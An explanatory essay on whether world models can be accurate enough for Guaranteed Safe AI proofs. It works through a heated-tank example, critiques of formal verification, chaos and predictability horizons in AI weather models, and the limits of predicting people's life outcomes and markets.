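# Can AI world models be accurate enough in chaotic and complex domains for formal safety guarantees to mean anything?

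## What is a formal safety guarantee, and why might the world be too complex for one?

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches to AI safety that combine a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of what counts as acceptable, and a checking procedure to produce a quantitative guarantee about an AI system. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. It proposed that a powerful AI would send its output, such as a plan, design or control signal, to a checker instead of acting on the world directly. The output would take effect only if the checker could show that it meets the stated safety standard.

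Advocates of formal safety guarantees distrust testing. Developers judge a new AI model largely by trying it out and having people attack it, and the attackers can miss things. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Calculating whether a bridge is safe requires a model of loads and steel, but the same calculation for an advanced AI requires a model of whatever the AI can affect, and critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough one.

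### The three components

Suppose a controller heats a tank of liquid and must keep it below 80 °C. That limit is the safety specification. The world model describes how the tank responds to the heater. Engineers have found that a minute of heating raises the temperature by at most 3 degrees, that the tank never warms while the heater is off, and that the thermometer is accurate to within a degree. The controller takes a reading every minute and keeps the heater off for the next minute if the reading is 75 °C or higher.

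The verifier, the third component, can now prove the specification with a short argument. If the heater is on, the reading was below 75 °C, so the true temperature was below 76 °C, and a minute later it is still below 79 °C. If the heater is off, the temperature does not rise. A tank that starts below 79 °C therefore stays below 79 °C for as long as the controller runs, which meets the specification with a degree to spare. The proof covers every possible sequence of readings, which no amount of testing could do, but it assumes that the engineers' three findings are correct.

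Without a world model, the verifier could still prove facts about the controller's inputs and outputs, for instance that it never sends the signal "on" after a reading of 75. But people care about outcomes, such as the temperature, and a proof about outcomes has to include a description of how the world turns signals into outcomes. The definition of GS AI therefore includes the demanding condition that the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that matter to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where feasible. The AI itself can remain a black box, because the verifier needs to check only its outputs.

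In a formal appendix Dalrymple and colleagues write the world model as a function:

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

Here S is the set of possible states of the world, A is the set of actions the AI can take, and O is the set of observations it can receive. Δ(O × S) is the set of all probability distributions over pairs of an observation and a next state, and P(…) is the collection of all sets of such distributions. Given a state and an action, the model therefore returns a set of probability distributions over what the AI will observe and the world's next state. For the tank, the state is the true temperature, the action is "on" or "off", and the observation is the thermometer reading.

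The model outputs a set of distributions, which statisticians call a credal set, because the modellers may be unable to justify any single one. Suppose the tank has a lid, workers sometimes leave it open, and nobody can say how often. The model returns one distribution for the open lid and another for the closed lid. If the chance of overshooting the limit in the next minute is 1 in 10,000 with the lid open and 1 in 1,000 with it closed, the guarantee for that minute has to use the worse figure, 1 in 1,000.

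A policy is a rule that picks actions, possibly at random, from the history of observations and actions. A specification assigns each pair of a policy and a world model a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. A GS AI system consists of the policy, the model, the specification and the verifier, provided that the verifier's result falls within a permitted range. These formulas depend on the real world only through the choice of m.

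### Six levels of world model

A guarantee's value therefore depends on where m comes from. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible sources of m by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The tank examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Level | World model | What it could look like for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design | A controller that has learned from past heating runs |
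| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next temperature and that nobody can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by asking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made | A program that proposes many accounts of heat flow and ranks the textbook one high |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have audited in full | Heat-flow equations with uncertain coefficients, which engineers have gone through line by line |
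| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Limits on heating that follow by proof from the physics of the liquid and the metal |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The controller never sends 'on' after a reading of 75 or more" |

Level 5 is the strongest level but also the narrowest, because a statement that holds in every possible world can constrain the signal but not the temperature. Engineers can write good models by hand when they know or control the surroundings, as with aircraft controllers. For an AI that deals with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, the paper concedes that hand-made models may not be accurate enough and that machine learning will have to produce the models instead. One system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its own sensors and weaker ones of the people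 around it.

Elsewhere in machine learning, "world model" usually means a trained network that predicts the consequences of actions, which is Level 1. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions and can persist when the system updates itself.

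Level 4 also has a limit, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe in a footnote. Even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough to determine whether a given molecule is toxic to humans. That depends on what human cells are like, which people have to measure because they can't deduce it from physics alone.

### Sound, precise and nondeterministic models

Much of the dispute is about what "accurate" means. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the paper by its co-author Nora Ammann, separates two qualities that people often conflate in ordinary speech. A model is sound if everything it implies about the real system is true. It is precise if it narrows the possibilities down to a small range. In her example, a model that implies only that some temperature will be less than 50 can be sound even though it leaves the exact value open.

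In the tank, the statement "a minute of heating adds at most 3 degrees" is sound as long as no minute ever adds more. The proof above used only this loose statement, not a more precise one such as "a minute of heating adds 2.1 degrees", which would be false for nearly every minute. A sound model allows every step that the real tank can take, so a limit that holds for everything the model allows also holds for the tank. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation.

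It is easy to make a model sound if it doesn't have to be precise. For example, a model that allows any temperature is sound but settles nothing. A world model is therefore accurate enough for a guarantee when it is sound for the quantities in the specification and precise enough to settle whether the AI meets the specification. Much of the disagreement is about how often a model can be both.

A sound model can represent uncertainty in two ways. If engineers have good data on how often a heating element fails, they can give the failure a probability. Otherwise they can use nondeterminism, which means that the model lists a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the proof must hold for all of them.

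Dalrymple and colleagues intend nondeterminism mainly for modelling people. They doubt that anyone can make a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and say that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. A nondeterministic model only has to allow for a worker either lifting the lid or leaving it shut, without predicting which will happen. However, the verifier then gives an absurd behaviour in the allowed set as much weight as a likely one, and does not account for any behaviour the modellers left out.

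### The objection

With these terms the case against GS AI fits into two premises and a conclusion.

1. A proof about outcomes protects people only if its world model is accurate enough.
2. Where an advanced AI could do the most damage, the world is too chaotic or too complex for anyone to build a model that is accurate enough, or to show that they have built one.
3. So in those places a formal guarantee does not protect people.

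Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal and cite chaotic dynamics as one reason for it. Their critics mean at least three different things by it, and answering one may not answer the others.

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow until a forecast of the exact state is worthless, even if the modeller has the equations exactly right. Andrew Dickson comes close to raising this problem in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes at length. Dickson argues that a GS AI system would need not only a model but also detailed and complete data about the initial state of the relevant parts of the world. His objection is about missing data, and chaos would make it much worse, because even very good data would not be useful for long. Ammann answers that only a deterministic model needs the full initial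 state, and that it is often enough to know that a variable will stay under some value. But she also writes that the approach suits domains "not dominated by chaotic dynamics", which concedes part of the point.

**Complexity.** A chaotic system may obey short, well-known equations, but nobody has an adequate set of rules for a human body or a society. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, stresses that reality is "partially unknown" as well as complicated. He criticizes a 2023 paper in which, as he reads it, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro asked that DNA synthesis machines formally verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and roughly estimates that scientists have yet to identify about 40% of the RNA in humans. According to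 Ammann, who disputes the claim, Dickson's essay goes further and holds that predicting a virus's virulence requires simulating an entire body at the molecular level.

Omohundro replied in a comment under Ammann's post that he and Tegmark never meant a machine that works out for itself which sequences are harmless. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can make nothing else. This leaves the hard biology to the board instead of the proof. It is a fair answer for that proposal, but it does not apply to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose example applications include a "bioengineering agent" that verifies whether the risk of harmful use of a given sequence stays below a conservative bound. The agent's world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease, and Hatfield-Dodds says that knowledge is missing.

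Social situations add a difficulty that more science might not remove. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) deals with world models that language models write to describe situations involving several stakeholders, their options and the consequences. Existing ways of scoring such models often assume there is a correct reference model, but the paper points out that in many of these situations there may be no determinate answer as to which model is correct. An auditor at Level 3 would then have no reference to check the world model against.

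Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, makes the most general version of the complexity argument. His lecture slides *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) describe an open world as one that contains unknown failure modes and novel categories and behaviours. In a comment that Ammann quotes, he concludes that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the proof would need a perfect measure of the gaps in the system's knowledge, and no such measure is possible. Even a complete account of biology would not solve this problem, because nobody can list in advance the new things that will appear.

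"Cannot" may be too strong, because the tank model's limit of 3 degrees a minute covers even heat sources no engineer has thought of, provided they stay within the limit. But Dietterich's argument does establish that nobody can be certain the limit is wide enough. His remedy, in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), is to treat safety as a matter of continuing control. Engineers watch for anomalies, near misses and departures from the conditions they designed for, and they never regard the design as finished.

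**The gap between model and world.** A proof is about a mathematical model of the tank, so it covers the real tank only if the model is accurate enough. This would be true even if the dynamics were predictable and the rules well known. Suppose scale builds up on the tank's heating element and a faulty relay sometimes lets through too much current, so that a minute of heating can now add 5 degrees. A tank at 75.9 °C can then reach 80.9 °C, which is over the limit, even though every step of the proof is still valid.

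Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. In a passage Ammann quotes, he writes that its engineers had a formal guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself or rule out a defective transistor stopping the computer. He expects that whatever researchers prove about AI will likewise concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Hatfield-Dodds tells advocates of such guarantees that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around", because someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather that person spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the dangers and asking directly why each would or would not arise.

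*Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a program that explores small puzzle environments, works out their rules, and writes them in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof mechanically. The program can then prove that a state is unreachable, even by sequences of actions it never tried. Lean checks that the proof follows from the learned rules, but only further interaction can test whether those rules fit the environment. Separating the two is useful because the program can trace a failed prediction to a particular rule and then check that rule. The test environments made such checks easy because actions were discrete and feedback was immediate and visible. The paper lists richer hidden states, delayed feedback and randomness among the conditions still to be tested.

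Few people on either side deny that there is a gap between world models and reality. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) grants that the gap between simulation and reality can never fully close, and argues on safety grounds for combining learned models with control theory or formal verification. Because of this gap, a guarantee deserves no more confidence than its world model. But a model can still deserve confidence despite the gap, as engineers' calculations for bridges do. To conclude that a world model deserves little confidence, a critic also needs a reason, such as chaos or complexity, to expect errors large enough to matter.

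Hatfield-Dodds objects to overclaiming, and says at the start of his talk that he is not against formal verification. In a comment under Ammann's post, he complains that advocates argue GS AI is feasible by talking about well-understood, closed domains, but argue it matters by citing the urgent need for guarantees on current or near-future AI. He adds that sound models tight enough to be useful are not feasible, and calls the contrary claim "risible". His first complaint is hard to dismiss, because a guarantee for a power grid's control software would need a very different world model from a guarantee for a general-purpose AI operating in society at large, so success with one is weak evidence about the other.

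### What advocates do and do not promise

One charge rests on a misreading. Dickson takes most advocates to believe that proofs can "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world, and says that claims about rough estimates of failure rates would be much more reasonable. The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is wider than that. It admits a proof, a bound on a probability, or an assurance that an estimate will converge on the right answer given enough computation. Ammann sets out the three kinds:

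- A yes-or-no proof establishes a statement outright, for example that two subsystems will never run at the same time.
- A sound bound establishes that a probability is no higher than some figure, for example that there is at most a 1% chance of a subsystem's temperature exceeding 15 °C while it operates.
- A proof of convergence establishes that an estimate would settle on a correct bound if the computation ran for long enough. It is the weakest of these, because the estimate at any given moment may have missed something important.

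Ammann writes that GS AI does not promise "100% safety". At the upper end of the paper's scale of verifiers, a formal proof can put the probability of failure at 0, but only "relative to the world model". The word "guaranteed" still invites readers to expect complete safety, and a commenter under Ammann's post who works on GS AI calls the name a misnomer if the method is only one imperfect layer of defence among several. Correcting this misreading does not answer the main objection, because a 1% probability of failure depends on the world model just as much as a probability of zero does.

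Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection. First, a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself, and the verifier can account for it, so that the strength of the guarantee reflects the model's reliability. Second, in many of the most worrying scenarios, AI systems endanger humanity by carrying out complicated plans with high reliability. If AI systems can become powerful enough to do that, it is reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. Third, any strategy for making AI safe has to rely on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

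## What does chaos make unpredictable, and what does it leave predictable?

Of the critics' reasons for distrusting world models, chaos is the most precise, because mathematicians can calculate how fast it spoils a forecast. Suppose a forecaster has exactly the right equations for a chaotic system but measures its starting state with a small error δ. The error grows exponentially, and after a time t it is roughly

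δ(t) ≈ δ e^(λt)

The growth rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Strictly, it is the long-run average growth rate of an infinitely small error:

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(δ→0) (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ)

A system with bounded motion and a positive λ is chaotic. An error grows about 2.7-fold in each period of length 1/λ, which physicists call the Lyapunov time.

A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches Δ, the largest error the user can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the predictability horizon:

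T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Better instruments make δ smaller, but the horizon depends only on its logarithm, so each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time, (ln 10)/λ. The exponent λ is a property of the system, so a more intelligent forecaster cannot reduce it. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of pinball, where no intelligence could plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times first.

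How much chaos limits forecasts depends heavily on the size of λ. AI Impacts notes that convection in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but probably with a Lyapunov time of at least 100,000 years, so chaos there puts no practical limit on human forecasts. A critic of a guarantee therefore has to show both that the domain is chaotic and that its prediction horizon is shorter than the period the guarantee covers.

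### A worked example

One of the simplest chaotic systems is the rule x → 4x(1 − x), which turns one number between 0 and 1 into another. If we write x as sin²θ, with the angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. The system's Lyapunov exponent λ is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69 per step.

If the starting value is off by one millionth and the user can tolerate an error of 0.1, the ratio Δ/δ is 100,000 and the horizon is ln(100,000)/ln 2, or about 17 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately adds only ln(1,000)/ln 2, or about 10 steps. The table shows two runs whose starting values differ by one millionth.

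| Step | Run starting at 0.300000 | Run starting at 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 17 | 0.973 | 0.999 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

In this pair the gap passes 0.1 at step 18, one step later than the formula gives, because the formula uses an average growth rate. By step 20 the runs are at opposite ends of the range, and knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

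It is still easy to prove that the value at step 1,000 or step 1,000,000 lies between 0 and 1. For any x in that range, the product x(1 − x) is never negative and never more than ¼, its value at x = ½. The next value therefore also lies between 0 and 1, and so does every value after it. The proof assumes only that the starting value is in that range.

The long-run frequencies are also predictable. The rule doubles the angle and folds back whatever passes 90 degrees. This stretches each half of the range over the whole range, so angles that start out evenly spread stay that way. The state is above 0.9 when the angle is above 71.6 degrees, which is the top 20.5% of the range. For almost every starting value, the state therefore spends about 20.5% of its time above 0.9. The corresponding distribution of x-values has density 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), called the invariant density because the rule leaves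 it unchanged.

The "almost" matters because a guarantee has to cover the exceptions too. A run that starts at exactly 0.75 stays there forever, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, so it never rises above 0.9. The bound from 0 to 1 holds for every run.

### States, statistics and bounds

A forecast of a state gives the value at a particular time, such as x at step 40. A statistic gives a frequency or a probability, and a bound gives limits that the value never crosses. In the example, chaos prevents forecasts of the state beyond the horizon, but it doesn't prevent statistics or bounds. It even makes some probabilities easier to calculate, because they gradually stop depending on where the system started. If the forecaster's uncertainty about the start is spread smoothly over some interval, however narrow, the chance that x exceeds 0.9 at step 1,000 is very close to 20.5%.

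These facts can settle some safety specifications but not others. The bound proves that x always stays below 2. It cannot prove that x always stays below 0.9, and for almost every starting value x will eventually exceed 0.9. The invariant density shows that x is below 0.9 about 79.5% of the time in the long run, so the system meets a specification that requires at least 75%. But we cannot decide whether it meets a specification that x be below 0.9 at step 40.

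Real systems are harder because nobody can calculate their long-run frequencies with one line of algebra. In discussing brains, AI Impacts also raises the possibility that the probability distribution itself changes chaotically, which would make even the statistics unpredictable.

### Lorenz's stronger claim

By the horizon formula, a forecaster can reach any horizon by making δ small enough, even if doing so is wildly impractical. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that some flows can't be predicted beyond a fixed horizon, however small δ is. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, explain that he used a simplified model of turbulence, in which errors in small motions spread to larger ones so quickly that even the largest motions become unpredictable after about two weeks.

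The argument depends on small motions changing faster than large ones. A gust lasts seconds, while a storm system lasts days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error takes 7 days to spread from the second-largest motions to the largest, 3.5 days to spread from the third-largest to the second-largest, and so on, with the time halving at each smaller size. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … days, which never exceeds 14, however small the motion where the error began. Measuring ever smaller eddies therefore extends the forecast by days at first, then hours, then minutes. No single λ describes such a system, because smaller errors grow faster.

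Many researchers use "butterfly effect" only for this finite limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lorenz's three-variable system from 1963, the best-known example of chaos, lacks the effect because it does not have many scales of motion.

Detailed simulations suggest that tiny errors spread through the atmosphere in three stages (Selz and Craig). They first grow where moist air rises and releases heat, and they scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Waves and outflow from the cloud tops then carry the errors outward. Finally, the errors grow through the large-scale circulation until planet-sized weather patterns are unpredictable too.

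### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

The two-week figure predates Lorenz's 1969 argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to Jule Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. The paper also reports criticism of Lorenz's model, which left out dissipation and other processes that matter for real weather. Lorenz himself later acknowledged that the model was a poor basis for estimating the limit.

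Models that include those processes give somewhat longer limits. In one 2019 estimate that Vonich and Hakim cite, cutting the initial error of current forecasts tenfold would extend skill in the mid-latitudes to about 15 days. In simulations detailed enough to represent storms directly, errors levelled off after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics. An ensemble, a set of forecasts that together represent the uncertainty, can average out random errors and keep some skill for about 23 days.

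Everyday forecasting has not yet reached the regime Lorenz described. Errors in the measured starting state are still large enough that they double about once a day, as in ordinary chaos. At that rate, a tenfold improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by (ln 10)/(ln 2), or about 3.3 days. Selz and Craig put the changeover at roughly 10% of today's starting errors. Below that, the fast growth of small errors dominates on average, and further improvements add less and less forecast time.

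All of these limits come from models. In an earlier paper, Selz and Craig (2023) note that nobody can observe the intrinsic limit, because that would require an exact copy of the Earth with one tiny change. Theory and simulation give good support for a finite horizon, but researchers still dispute its exact length.

### Do AI weather models reproduce the limit?

AI weather models are the most successful trained world models of a chaotic system. Developers train them on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather, and according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, they beat the best physics-based models on many common measures of skill while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. They are Level 1 models in the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues, meaning trained simulators whose inner workings nobody can interpret.

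In 2023 Selz and Craig tested whether one of them, Pangu-Weather, shows the butterfly effect. They ran Pangu and a physics-based model, ICON, several times from the weather of 26 June 2021, adding a different small disturbance each time. In one set of runs the disturbances were as large as current measurement errors, and in another they were a thousand times smaller. They then measured how far the winds in each set had diverged after three days.

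The two models roughly agreed when the disturbances were full-sized. When the disturbances were tiny, the variance between runs of ICON's most detailed version grew by about five orders of magnitude within 12 hours. The variance between Pangu's runs grew only about threefold in three days, which left it five orders of magnitude below ICON's. A forecaster who relied on Pangu alone would wrongly conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

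The 2026 study by Selz and Craig covered six AI models, including a hybrid that computes large-scale air flow from physical equations. None reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise and was unrelated to areas of rain. In two of the models, the fast growth disappeared when the researchers ran them on a different type of processor.

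Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing effect to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They trained networks on a standard test system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at coarse time intervals, had a Lyapunov exponent for the large scales about one-eighth of the true value, but forecast those variables about seven times better than networks trained on the full data. Pangu, which comes in versions with different time steps, shows the same trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps stayed skilful for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version showed butterfly-like error growth and lost its skill after 2.0 days.

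A model can forecast large-scale weather better by leaving out most of the detail, but this can mislead a verifier that has to decide how far to trust the model. If the verifier estimated the forecast horizon by slightly disturbing the model's starting state, it would find that errors grew far too slowly and would certify forecasts far beyond the point where they fail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that an AI model is not wrong merely because it disagrees with a physics-based simulation. But a guarantee needs evidence that the slower growth is real, and good scores on ordinary forecasts do not provide it.

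### Could better starting data extend the horizon?

Vonich and Hakim's 2025 experiment is the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast, another AI weather model, from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and repeatedly adjusted each starting state to bring the forecast closer to the weather that followed. The adjustments reduced the ten-day error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they extended the procedure to 32 days, and the forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days.

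They infer that the atmosphere's large-scale motions are probably predictable for at least a month, and that small, fast-growing errors may affect those motions only weakly. If so, AI models' failure to reproduce the butterfly effect does little to reduce the accuracy of their large-scale forecasts.

The procedure shows that a starting state exists from which GraphCast stays close to the real weather for weeks. But it can't be used for forecasting, because finding that state requires a record of the weather being predicted. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this limitation and leave real-time use to future research.

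It is also unclear whether the adjusted states describe the atmosphere more accurately or contain errors that happen to cancel GraphCast's own. When the researchers gave the same states to Pangu, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast that day. Part of that difference arises because Pangu accepts fewer variables and only one of GraphCast's two starting times.

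In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) examined this ambiguity by adjusting GraphCast's internal weights while leaving the starting state alone. The forecasts improved about as much as they had when the starting state was adjusted, so an improved forecast cannot by itself show whether the data or the model was at fault. They then allowed a change to the starting state only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu's forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' error reductions from 64% to 10%, which suggests that much of the original adjustment to the starting state had compensated for flaws in GraphCast.

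The limit could still be longer than two weeks. But a safety guarantee has to use the horizon forecasters can achieve with the data they have when they make the forecast, and these experiments do not lengthen that horizon.

### Forecasting probabilities and extremes

Beyond the horizon, a world model can still give probabilities. Weather services run an ensemble of forecasts, and if 10 of 50 contain a gale, they put its chance at about 20%. Such probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that gales happen about 20% of the time when the forecast chance is 20%. If the forecasts in an ensemble are too similar, it will understate the chance of unusual weather.

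*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four AI systems built to produce ensembles with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF. Each system made 50 forecasts for the five days from 26 June 2021. For weather patterns thousands of kilometres across, the AI ensembles spread out realistically. At about 400 km, three had a realistic spread at the start, but the fourth, NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's variance and did not catch up. The study covers a single start date and measures how spread grows, not calibration. More direct evidence on calibration comes from work that Chen and colleagues cite, in which Pangu ensembles built with three kinds of initial disturbance all understated the forecast uncertainty.

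The evidence is least reassuring for extremes, which matter most for safety. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite several studies in which AI models failed to forecast "gray swans", events more extreme than anything in their training data. One of these studies, from 2026, found that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models did. AI models can sometimes make up for a lack of local precedent by learning from similar events in other regions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave open whether the missing small-scale growth makes the AI models' probabilities badly calibrated.

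Part of the difficulty is a shortage of data. In the worked example, the invariant density follows from the equation. Rare storms can also have stable long-run frequencies despite chaos, but those frequencies have to be estimated from records or from simulations that people trust. A storm that strikes a given place once in 200 years on average has about an 82% chance of being absent from a 40-year record.

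### Which safety specifications does chaos threaten?

Suppose an AI operates the gates of a dam, and the people downstream want a guarantee that the reservoir will not overflow. The weather that fills the reservoir is chaotic, but the guarantee could take several forms.

| Form | Example | Data needed about the starting state | Does chaos threaten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant state | The AI will lower the water just before the storm that arrives in 40 days | The state of the whole atmosphere, perhaps more exactly than anyone could ever measure it | Yes |
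| Near state | The AI will lower the water before any storm due in the next two days | Ordinary weather observations | Only slightly, because the errors have little time to grow |
| Statistic | The chance of an overflow in any year is at most 1 in 10,000 | Little or none for the distant future | Not by itself, but someone must know how often extreme rain occurs |
| Bound | The reservoir will not overflow as long as inflow stays below a stated maximum | The water level, to within a known error | No |

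Dickson is right to demand detailed and complete data about the initial state when a specification depends on a state far in the future. The demand even understates the problem, because if Lorenz was right, no finite improvement in the data would make a 40-day forecast of a particular storm possible. But proving a bound requires only a water gauge and a justified maximum for the inflow, just as the proof about the heated tank required only a thermometer accurate to within a degree. Ammann's reply to Dickson therefore holds for bounds, and she concedes more than she needs to about chaotic domains, because the dam has a provable bound even though chaotic weather fills it.

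If the upper bound that engineers can justify for inflow is more than the gates can release, however, no proof is possible, even if such an inflow would almost never happen. Engineers can then build bigger gates, accept a probability instead, or keep the water lower all year. A verifier can also track a set of possible states that widens as errors grow. An operator can correct course as new measurements arrive, much as AI Impacts says anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their inputs daily.

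GS AI is hardest to apply when the harm depends on which path a chaotic system takes and the worst path is unacceptable. For example, an AI might propose releasing an engineered organism outdoors that would do no damage under most wind conditions but a great deal under a few. If the release has effects for months, nobody can forecast the winds that will matter, so the verifier needs either an upper bound on the damage under all possible winds or reliable probabilities for the dangerous ones. Both also require sound knowledge of how the organism behaves, which even a perfect weather forecast would not provide.

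## How far can people, markets and societies be predicted?

Engineers can use physics and rainfall records to look for a limit on a dam's inflow. But if an AI's effects depend on people, its world model also has to cover what those people will do, which is difficult for three reasons. The modeller may lack information about them. Their choices may depend on accidents and on each other, so the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. And they may change their behaviour in response to a forecast, or to a policy based on it, so using a model can make it false. More data helps only with the first problem.

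### What the records leave out

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe the Fragile Families Challenge, their contest to predict how children's lives would turn out. It used data from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000, along with their families. Contestants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected from birth to age 9 through interviews, home visits and psychological tests. For half the families they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, and the household's material hardship, eviction, job loss and job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other half, whose results the organisers held back.

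The organisers scored entries by R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect prediction. Of the 160 teams with valid entries, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than with guessing the average, because R² compares squared errors (√0.8 ≈ 0.89). A simple benchmark with four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many entries. The choice of method mattered little, since even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth.

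The models were especially poor at predicting rare misfortunes. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, only 6% of the training families had been evicted, while 21% had experienced a layoff, and this difference makes R² hard to compare across outcomes. Salganik and colleagues found large errors for the families who suffered such an event and small errors for the rest. A model can therefore look accurate for most families while giving almost no warning of an eviction or layoff.

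To find out where the errors in predicted grades came from, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They split the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Here Y is the child's grade average, X is everything on record about the child, and f(X) is the prediction. The term E[Var(Y | X)] is the irreducible error, the spread of grades among children with identical records. The remaining term is the learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average for such children. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error.

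The interviews gave many examples of irreducible error. One girl's father died after the last survey, which was done when she was 9, so the survey could not have recorded his death. Her mother became depressed, and the girl eventually dropped out of school. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 reported 1.75, because he spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. Another girl did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble. "Irreducible" here means irreducible using only these records, since a longer survey might have recorded the neighbour's help.

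Asking more questions also makes the averages harder to learn, because each question adds a variable. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. An expert could cut the list to 1,000 variables and allow them to interact only in pairs, but that would still leave 500,500 quantities to estimate from 2,121 training cases. Lundberg and colleagues expect life outcomes to be generally hard to predict from survey data, except perhaps when the horizon is very short, such as a day, or when an outcome's past value is a good guide to its future one. They did not measure how large each part of the error is, so it remains unclear how much the scores could improve with better records.

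### The same songs with different hits

Some prediction errors would remain even with perfect records, but this is hard to show because history happens only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around the problem by running the same market several times at once. Their 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Each world's download counts started from zero.

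Different songs became hits in different worlds. A song's share of downloads varied more between these worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts. The differences grew when the researchers made the counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity. The songs were identical and the audiences indistinguishable, so knowing more about either would not have explained the differences. Still, the songs that the group that saw no counts liked best never did very badly, and those it liked least never did extremely well. The researchers expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and media attention.

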